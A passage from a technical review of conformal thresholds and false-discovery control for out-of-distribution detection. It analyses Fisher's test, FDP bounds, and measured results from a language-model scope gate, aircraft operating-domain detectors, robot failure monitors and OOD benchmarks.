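*A Closer Look at Generalized BH Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Wu and Liu, 2025) studies this dependence for the generalised BH procedure. Ma, Wu and Liu find that, given the calibration set, the expected "true positive rate" follows a Beta distribution that depends on the target level and the size of the set. They probably mean the share of normal inputs accepted, since the distribution of a detection rate would also depend on the OOD inputs. They conclude that small calibration sets tend to degrade the procedure and propose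 combining several sets of p-values to compensate. Combining p-values can make better use of scarce data, but it can't add information about the tail that the data do not contain.

The calibration-conditional p-values described earlier address the problem more directly. Once the calibration set is fixed, the p-values of different inputs are independent, so the 1 − δ guarantee also applies to the FDR of every later batch.

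### How Fisher's test fails

Sometimes the question is whether a batch contains any anomalies at all. Fisher's combination test adds up the evidence from all m p-values:

T = −2 × (log p₁ + … + log p_m).

If all the inputs are normal and the p-values are independent, T follows a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, which has mean 2m. The test raises an alarm when T exceeds the 95th percentile of this distribution, so the nominal false-alarm rate is 5%.

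This test is not valid for conformal p-values because they are correlated. The correlation between any two is only 1/(n + 2), but a batch has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and their combined effect multiplies the variance of T by about 1 + γ, where γ = m/n is the number of test inputs per calibration input. When γ = 3, the standard deviation of T is about twice what the test assumes.

Bates and colleagues derive the true false-alarm rate for large samples. The table gives the values of their formulas at a nominal 5%.

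| Test inputs per calibration input (γ) | Average false-alarm rate | 90th percentile over calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 35.8% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 31.0% | 99.2% |

At γ = 3 the average false-alarm rate is four times the nominal rate, and for one operator in ten the test raises a false alarm on at least 71.7% of normal batches. The median rate is still 5%. The average is so high because an unlucky calibration set makes all the p-values slightly too small, and in a large batch these slight errors add up to strong apparent evidence. These figures don't depend on the network or the score.

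The corrected test raises an alarm only if

T − 2m ≥ √(1 + γ) × (c − 2m),

where c is the original chi-square cutoff. In other words, T must exceed its mean by √(1 + γ) times as much as before. With 100 calibration inputs and 300 test inputs, the mean is 600 and the cutoff rises from 658 to 716. Dividing T by √(1 + γ) might seem simpler, but this also halves the mean when γ is 3. T would then have to reach 1,316, and the test would miss nearly everything.

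The corrected false-alarm rate is 5% for large samples, but again only on average over calibration sets. By the same calculation, one calibration set in ten still gives a rate above 14% at γ = 3. Using a larger calibration set works better, because it reduces γ, which lowers both the average error and the differences between operators.

### Choosing the cutoff after seeing the flags

FDR control also holds only on average over batches, so the share of wrong flags in one batch can be well above q. And the guarantee no longer holds if the operator runs BH at 5%, finds too few anomalies and tries 10% instead. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) addresses both problems with an upper limit on the false discovery proportion that holds for all cutoffs at once.

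Their method uses the fact that the joint distribution of p-values for normal inputs is known exactly. If all m inputs are normal, their ranks among the calibration scores behave like the ranks of m uniform random numbers among n others. A computer can simulate this many times and find a curve G(t) such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of normal p-values at or below t is at most G(t) for every t. The number of wrong flags is then at most m × G(t), whatever cutoff the operator picks, and

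false discovery proportion ≤ m × G(t) / number of flags.

Suppose G(0.01) is 0.02 for a batch of 1,000 inputs. At most 20 normal inputs then have p-values of 0.01 or less. If 60 inputs are flagged for having p-values that low, at most a third of the flags are wrong.

Song and colleagues tighten the limit by comparing cutoffs. Suppose a stricter cutoff gives 50 flags, with a limit of 5 wrong ones, and a looser cutoff gives 60, with a limit of 20. The looser cutoff adds only 10 flags, so at most 15 of the 60 can be wrong. They also estimate an upper limit for the number of normal inputs in the batch, which helps when anomalies are common.

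The confidence level of 1 − δ applies to one calibration set and one batch together. It does not guarantee the limit for all later batches that use the same calibration set, and an unlucky set makes failures more likely in each of them. An operator who wants to explore one batch freely should find this method more useful than plain BH. Calibration-conditional p-values are better suited to a detector that will run for years.

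### Anomalies that come in clusters

Attacks on a computer network may come mainly at certain hours, and faults may affect one part of a factory. If the 100 OOD inputs in the earlier example all arrive in one hour, along with 3,900 normal ones, the same detector gives 80 correct flags and 195 false alarms in that hour. About 29% of those flags are correct, compared with 1.6% for the whole batch. If we knew in advance when or where anomalies were more likely, we could use looser cutoffs there and stricter ones elsewhere.

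Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, do this by dividing each p-value by a weight, which is larger where anomalies seem more common. The weighted values are no longer valid p-values, so they need a new calibration. Sun and colleagues pair each test input with an extra normal input, called its mirror, and give both the same weight. If the test input is normal, either member of the pair is equally likely to have the smaller weighted value. For any cutoff, the number of pairs in which the mirror has the smaller value, and that value is below the cutoff, therefore indicates how many wrong flags to expect. The estimated false discovery proportion is

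(1 + pairs won by the mirror) / pairs won by the test input.

If mirrors win 3 pairs and test inputs win 50, the estimate is (3 + 1)/50, or 8%, so the procedure can flag those 50 inputs at a 10% target. The weights can come from the test data, as long as swapping a test input with its mirror would not change them.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, a 10% target requires at least ten flags, so the method can't report an isolated anomaly. It also needs as many mirror inputs as test inputs, in addition to the calibration set. The batch of 100,000 would therefore need another 100,000 inputs known to be normal. The method suits large archives with plenty of verified normal data and anomalies that cluster, but it is of little use to an operator who has only 1,000 calibration images.

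## Conformal and plain thresholds in measured tests

Two thresholds on the same score differ only in where they cut its ranking of inputs. Replacing a plain threshold with a conformal one therefore moves a detector along its ROC curve but can't raise the curve. A measured comparison can show whether the false-positive rate (FPR) is near its target, how many OOD inputs the detector catches at that rate, and what data the operator needed.

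### A gate for a language-model service

A company may want its shopping assistant to turn away a request for medical advice before the language model spends any computation on an answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, build a gate for this purpose. A logistic regression reads the model's internal activations at the last token of a request and returns a score for how far out of scope the request looks. They fit it on in-scope requests and on examples from a known out-of-scope source, and use further known examples to choose the layer. They then set a conformal threshold on separate in-scope requests, with a 5% target. (They write this target as ε and keep α for a test on streams of requests, described below.)

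They compare this threshold with one tuned on the ROC curve, using the same score.

| In-scope data | Conformal: FPR | Conformal: detection rate | ROC-tuned: FPR | ROC-tuned: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups) | 4.5% | 100% | 0% | 93.4% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 4.0% | 100% | 0% | 95.4% |
| Banking requests (CLINC150) | 8.6% | 100% | 0% | 94.3% |
| Travel requests (CLINC150) | 1.1% | 100% | 0% | 94.1% |
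| Banking requests (Banking77) | 1.4% | 94.5% | 1.4% | 94.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the conformal threshold keeps false rejections close to the target. Whether the measured rates support this depends on the sample sizes, which they don't give for this comparison. Their general protocol uses five random seeds, with 10% of the in-scope data for calibration and 20% for testing. With 100 calibration requests and 200 test requests, a single measured rate would have a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, so none of the five rates would be surprising. With 1,000 calibration requests and 2,000 test requests, the standard deviation would be 0.84 points, and three of the five rates would be more than four standard deviations from the target. If the rates are averages over the five seeds, the same deviations are harder to attribute to chance.

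The ROC-tuned threshold flagged no in-scope requests on four of the datasets and missed about one out-of-scope request in twenty. Li and colleagues count the missed requests against it. But suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are out of scope. At the rates for film reviews, the conformal threshold would wrongly reject 396 requests and miss none, while the tuned threshold would wrongly reject none and miss about five. Most operators would prefer the tuned threshold here, unless a missed request does about 80 times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

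On the film-review dataset, the in-scope and out-of-scope scores hardly overlap. The AUROC in the paper's main comparison of detectors rounded to 1.0000, so a threshold between the two in the table should make almost no errors of either kind. The conformal rule can't be used to locate that threshold because it uses only in-scope data. It flags about 5% of in-scope requests whether or not this catches anything extra. An operator who has seen the gap between the scores could keep the conformal rule and lower the target false-positive rate, provided the calibration set is large enough.

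The zeros for the tuned threshold need some caution. Li and colleagues describe them as reductions on the validation split, so they may have measured them on data that also helped set the threshold. They add that a tuned threshold has no finite-sample control over false rejections. Tuning alone doesn't provide this control, but a test on fresh data can bound the false-positive rate (FPR). If a fixed threshold flags none of 200 new in-scope requests, its FPR is below 1.5% with 95% confidence, however the operator chose it.

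Li and colleagues also plot results for a fixed raw threshold but give no numbers for it. They report that it can be far too strict because the scale of the scores varies between models and datasets.

### The same rule with different scores

Another of their experiments keeps the layer and the conformal rule fixed and changes only the score. Detection rates differ far more between scores than they did between threshold rules. The table gives averages over random seeds, again with a 5% target.

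| Score | Unfamiliar task: AUROC | Unfamiliar task: detection rate | Other banking intents: AUROC | Other banking intents: detection rate | Paraphrases of in-scope requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.75 | 40% | 0.45 | 4% | 13% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0% | 0.70 | 18% | 100% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.80 | 0% | 0.60 | 9% | 73% |

For the unfamiliar task, the in-scope data were newsgroup posts, the known OOD examples were short questions, and the test inputs came from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Although the Mahalanobis distance had the highest AUROC, it flagged none of the OOD inputs, because they scored higher than a typical post but lower than the top 5% of posts. Logistic regression had a lower AUROC but ranked more of the OOD inputs at the very top. Its result varied widely across seeds, with a standard deviation of 26 points.

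The result for banking intents is hard to reconcile with the comparison of threshold rules, where the gate caught 94.5% of OOD requests on Banking77. In the banking-intent test, with 38 of the dataset's intents in scope and 39 out of scope, the same kind of score caught 4%, slightly worse than random flagging. Li and colleagues don't explain the gap, but it may have arisen because the tests differed in how closely their requests resembled the OOD examples used to fit the score. Whatever the reason, the 94.5% is a poor guide to what the gate would catch in service.

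A language model rewrote 500 in-scope banking requests without changing what the customer wanted. The Mahalanobis gate, whose conformal threshold was set to reject 5% of normal requests, rejected all 500 paraphrases. Sampling error can't explain this result. The paraphrases come from a different distribution, so the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to them, and a plain percentile threshold from the same calibration set would have done no better. Logistic regression flagged only 13%, probably because it had learned from its fitting examples to ignore some differences in wording.

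Li and colleagues also tested streams of unchanged film reviews, and in this experiment the calibration worked as the theory predicts. The in-scope data came from 5,000 reviews, so each calibration set had about 500. The gate flagged an average of 6% of new reviews with logistic regression and 5% with the two distances. The standard deviation across seeds was about 1 point, close to the 0.97 points that the Beta law predicts for 500 calibration inputs.

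### Evidence from a stream of requests

The gate decides about one request at a time. Li and colleagues add a test of whether it is rejecting a whole stream more often than its calibration allows. The test starts with an evidence value of 1 and updates it after every request. With a baseline rejection rate b and an assumed higher rate p₁, it multiplies the evidence by

- p₁/b if the gate rejects the request
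- (1 − p₁)/(1 − b) if the gate accepts it.

The default p₁ is 30%. If b is 5%, a rejection multiplies the evidence by 6 and an acceptance multiplies it by 0.737. If the true rejection rate is also 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.737 = 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the evidence then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. This limit holds even if the operator checks after every request and can stop at any time.

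Three rejections in a row at the start raise the evidence to 216, which is enough for an alarm. An alarm typically takes about nine requests at a rejection rate of 40% and about 64 at 18%. Below 14.6% the evidence tends to shrink, although a chance run of rejections can still raise it past 100.

The experiments agree with this arithmetic. The Mahalanobis gate, which rejected 18% of requests with other banking intents, raised an alarm in 76% of those streams. On normal film reviews, between 0% and 2% of streams had an alarm for all the scores tested. The number of streams overstates the precision of these figures, because each seed contributed 20 reorderings of the same decisions.

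The 1% limit assumes that the gate's realised FPR is no higher than b. Li and colleagues set b to the target plus 1/(n + 1), or 5.2% for 500 calibration inputs. This allowance is often too small, since about 40% of calibration sets of that size give a realised FPR above 5.2%. Qian and colleagues found a more severe form of this problem in streams of p-values. The high value of p₁ leaves some slack. With b at 5%, the chance of a false alarm at some point in a normal stream is at most 3.7% if the realised FPR is 7%, and at most about 17% if it is 10%. An operator who needs the full 1% limit could set b to an upper confidence bound for the realised FPR.

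An alarm also doesn't show that the requests are out of scope. The Mahalanobis gate raised one in every stream of paraphrased banking requests.

### Repeated calibration on synthetic data

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) gives the cleanest recent check of false-positive rates, although its detector is not a neural network. Its goal is to describe the conditions under which an AI system should operate, such as the speeds and altitudes an aircraft system has encountered. The method places a bell-shaped function on each recorded data point and combines these functions into an affinity between 0 and 1, which is high near the recorded points. The detector flags inputs with low affinity.

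They tested the conformal threshold on three synthetic regions, two in two dimensions and one in five. Calibration sets had 250, 500 or 2,500 points, and each test used 5,000 new points from inside the region and 5,000 from outside. Over 20 repetitions, they report these ranges for the FPR:

- 0.63% to 1.10% for a 1% target
- 4.93% to 5.23% for a 5% target
- 9.85% to 10.35% for a 10% target.

The detector flagged between 93.6% and 99.8% of the points outside the regions.

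These ranges are too narrow to describe single detectors. With 250 calibration points and a 5% target, the measured rates of 20 detectors would typically range from about 2.5% to 7.5%. Christensen and colleagues probably averaged the 20 repetitions for each combination of region and calibration size and reported the lowest and highest averages. If so, the deviations are no larger than chance would produce. The experiment confirms that the average rate is close to the target, as the marginal guarantee promises.

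In the same paper, Christensen and colleagues built regions from recorded states of two aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one vertical and one horizontal, and set a conformal threshold with a target false-positive rate of 10%. They then tested a million artificial points for each system. Among points within the known operating limits, the detector flagged 41% for the vertical system and 54% for the horizontal one, far above the target.

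Sampling noise is negligible with so many points. The recorded flights never covered large parts of the permitted range, but many test points were drawn uniformly from that range. The guarantee covers only states drawn from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so the results don't violate it. But someone who took "normal" to mean "within the operating limits" would have expected 10%.

### A robot monitor with an uncorrected percentile

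Some methods set a threshold from a percentile of held-out data but leave out the final conformal correction. One example is *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026), which monitors robots handling objects. It tracks each object's position and compares the movements, and the relations between objects, with those in successful demonstrations. The threshold varies over the course of an episode. To set its width, Rolland and colleagues take the largest deviation in each held-out successful episode and use the plain (1 − α) percentile of these maxima. They say that the corrected version would control the error rate per trajectory, and they describe the level of their own version as "approximate".

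This description is fair, and the size of the error depends on the number of episodes. With 30 calibration episodes and a 10% target, the plain percentile would flag 12.9% of normal episodes on average and the conformal threshold 9.7%. One detector's realised FPR would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so an operator would have trouble noticing the difference. Still, the correction only requires taking the next-higher score, and robot episodes are often scarce enough for it to matter.

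Rolland and colleagues also give some idea of how much performance a detector loses when nobody tunes its threshold on failures. They measure performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines both kinds of error and equals 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for random guessing. They report the highest MCC that any fixed threshold could achieve on the labelled test data and the MCC with the threshold calibrated on successful episodes. All values are averages over ten seeds, with the calibration data redrawn for each seed.

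| Dataset | Best MCC with hindsight | MCC with calibrated threshold | Strongest rival, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotFails (four tasks) | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Watchdog (two tasks) | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.33 |

The loss is 0.07 on one dataset and 0.08 on the other. A threshold tuned on separate failures would probably recover only part of this, because the best threshold was chosen using the test labels. The improvement over the strongest rival is about four to seven times the loss, though this comparison is approximate because the calibrated threshold varies with time. As in Li and colleagues' experiments, the choice of score mattered much more than the choice of threshold rule.

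### Where the improvement comes from

A conformal threshold differs from the crudest alternatives in that it uses held-out scores instead of training scores, sets the level by rank instead of by a raw value, and includes a finite-sample correction of about one rank. None of these studies measures the effect of each difference separately, but the score used by Christensen and colleagues is simple enough to estimate them.

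Held-out data is especially important for this score. Every recorded point with its own bell-shaped function has an affinity of exactly 1, because that function peaks there. Any percentile of these training scores is therefore 1, and a detector with that threshold would flag practically every new input. The error is usually smaller for neural scores. For example, if normal scores follow a bell curve and the training scores are a fifth of a standard deviation lower than new ones, a threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores flags 7.4% of new normal inputs instead of 5%.

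Setting the threshold by rank also makes a large difference. Christensen and colleagues tried a raw affinity threshold of 0.5 on several synthetic regions. On a two-dimensional ring, the detector missed 1.6% of outside points. On the five-dimensional region it missed 86%, because many overlapping functions pushed the affinity close to 1 almost everywhere. With conformal thresholds, it missed at most 6.4% on any of the three regions, including the five-dimensional one. The two experiments drew their test points separately, but sampling differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

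A percentile of held-out scores would have given nearly all the same benefit. The next table shows how much the finite-sample correction adds at the calibration set sizes used in these tests.

| n | Target | Held-out percentile: mean FPR | Conformal: mean FPR | Standard deviation for one detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1% | 1.20% | 0.80% | 0.56 points |
| 250 | 5% | 5.18% | 4.78% | 1.34 points |
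| 2,500 | 1% | 1.04% | 1.00% | 0.20 points |
| 2,500 | 5% | 5.04% | 5.00% | 0.44 points |

With 2,500 calibration points and a 5% target, the conformal correction changes the average FPR by 0.04 percentage points. Even an average over 20 repetitions would have a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points, so the experiment could not have distinguished the conformal threshold from the plain percentile. It could have distinguished them with 250 calibration points and a 1% target. If the reported figures are averages, the lowest, 0.63%, is compatible with the conformal value of 0.80% but is more than three standard deviations below the percentile's 1.20%.

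Held-out data and ranks account for nearly all of the improvement when the calibration set is large enough to leave many scores above the threshold.

### Known anomalies can improve the score

Known OOD examples are useful even if the operator doesn't use them to set the threshold. Li and colleagues use them to fit the score itself. On Banking77, their gate's AUROC was 0.96, against 0.67 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.47 for maximum softmax probability. Part of the difference comes from the additional data, because the two standard scores used no OOD examples.

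Christensen and colleagues also adapt the score by narrowing the bell-shaped functions near known bad points until the affinity there is low enough. This reduced the share of missed points from 4.2% to 0.55% on held-out points from a dangerous region, where two aircraft are close in altitude and about to meet.

The adjustment can also lower the affinity of nearby normal points. In a separate test with a fixed raw threshold, it caused up to 5% of the normal points that had previously passed to fail. Christensen and colleagues therefore calibrate the conformal threshold after the adjustment. This seems the best way to combine the two kinds of data, because the known anomalies improve the ROC curve and fresh normal data then set the FPR. The improvement may not extend to other kinds of anomalies.

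### Corrected benchmark results

In 2024, Novello and colleagues applied conformal methods to benchmark results, without deploying a particular threshold. They replaced the measured FPR at each point on the ROC curve with an upper limit, computed using the Monte Carlo adjustment of Bates and colleagues. With probability 1 − δ over the draw of the normal test images, these limits hold for all thresholds at once. Novello and colleagues call the area under the resulting curve the conformal AUROC.

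The table shows their results for the four scores introduced at the start, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD images come from the "near" group of the OpenOOD benchmark, the datasets most similar to CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the share of normal images flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images.

| Score | AUROC, measured | AUROC, δ = 0.05 | AUROC, δ = 0.01 | FPR at 95% detection, measured | FPR at 95% detection, δ = 0.01 |
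|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 87.7% | 86.8% | 86.6% | 53.6% | 55.8% |
| Energy | 86.9% | 86.1% | 85.9% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 86.7% | 85.7% | 85.5% | 46.2% | 48.4% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.7% | 89.9% | 89.7% | 34.5% | 36.7% |

Across 18 detectors and three training datasets, the correction to the AUROC at δ = 0.01 ranged from about 0.8 to 2.0 points. Novello and colleagues note that new methods are often claimed to lead such benchmarks by a fraction of a point. But the correction rarely changes the detectors' ranking, because it applies to all of them in the same way.

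Two detectors may be distinguishable even when their AUROC values differ by less than the correction. They were tested on the same images, so they share much of the sampling error, and a direct test of the difference would be more sensitive. The correction covers only the normal images. The detection rates also come from finite samples, but the correction leaves them as measured.

The corrections were larger on ADBench, a collection of mostly smaller anomaly-detection datasets. At δ = 0.05, the AUROC of an isolation forest fell from 0.73 to 0.70 on one dataset and from 0.70 to 0.54 on another. Novello and colleagues see this as evidence that conclusions from such benchmarks are brittle.

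Some of the largest corrections look like errors in the computation. On the musk dataset, one detector's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.22, while another's fell only from 0.95 to 0.85. A detector that separates the data perfectly has an FPR near zero at almost every detection rate, and the upper limit adds least when the FPR is near zero. The first detector's AUROC should therefore have fallen less than the second's.

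In their 2026 comparison of detectors, Li and colleagues cite this work but report the ordinary AUROC and FPR. The corrected figures would be most useful to someone who needs a cautious estimate to certify a detector, and less useful for choosing between detectors.

### Which rule suits which situation

A conformal threshold on held-out scores is the sensible default for most operators with a reasonable supply of normal data. It is as easy to compute as a percentile threshold, and its average FPR is never higher. Tuning on known OOD examples makes the most sense when the operator knows what kind of anomaly to expect and can quantify the harm from each kind of error. After tuning, a separate test on fresh normal inputs can bound the FPR.

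| Situation | Conformal threshold | Held-out percentile | Fixed raw value | Tuned on known OOD examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large n, with 50 or more calibration inputs expected above the threshold | Average FPR at or just below α | Average FPR within about 2% of α | FPR unknown until tested | FPR depends on the tuning, but fresh normal data can measure it well |
| Small n, with fewer than 10 expected above the threshold | Average FPR at most α, but one detector can be far off | Average FPR can exceed α by 10% of its value or more | FPR unknown and hard to measure | Unreliable, because few normal scores lie near the threshold |
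| Tiny α, below 1/(n + 1) | Flags nothing | Flags inputs above the highest calibration score, so average FPR exceeds α | May work, but n inputs can't confirm it | May work, but n inputs can't confirm it |
| Known OOD examples | Can use them to build the score, but not to set the threshold | Same as conformal | They can show whether the value is reasonable | Can balance the two errors for anomalies of the known kind |
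| Drift in normal inputs | Limit no longer holds; needs new normal data | Same as conformal | FPR changes unpredictably | May need new data of both kinds |
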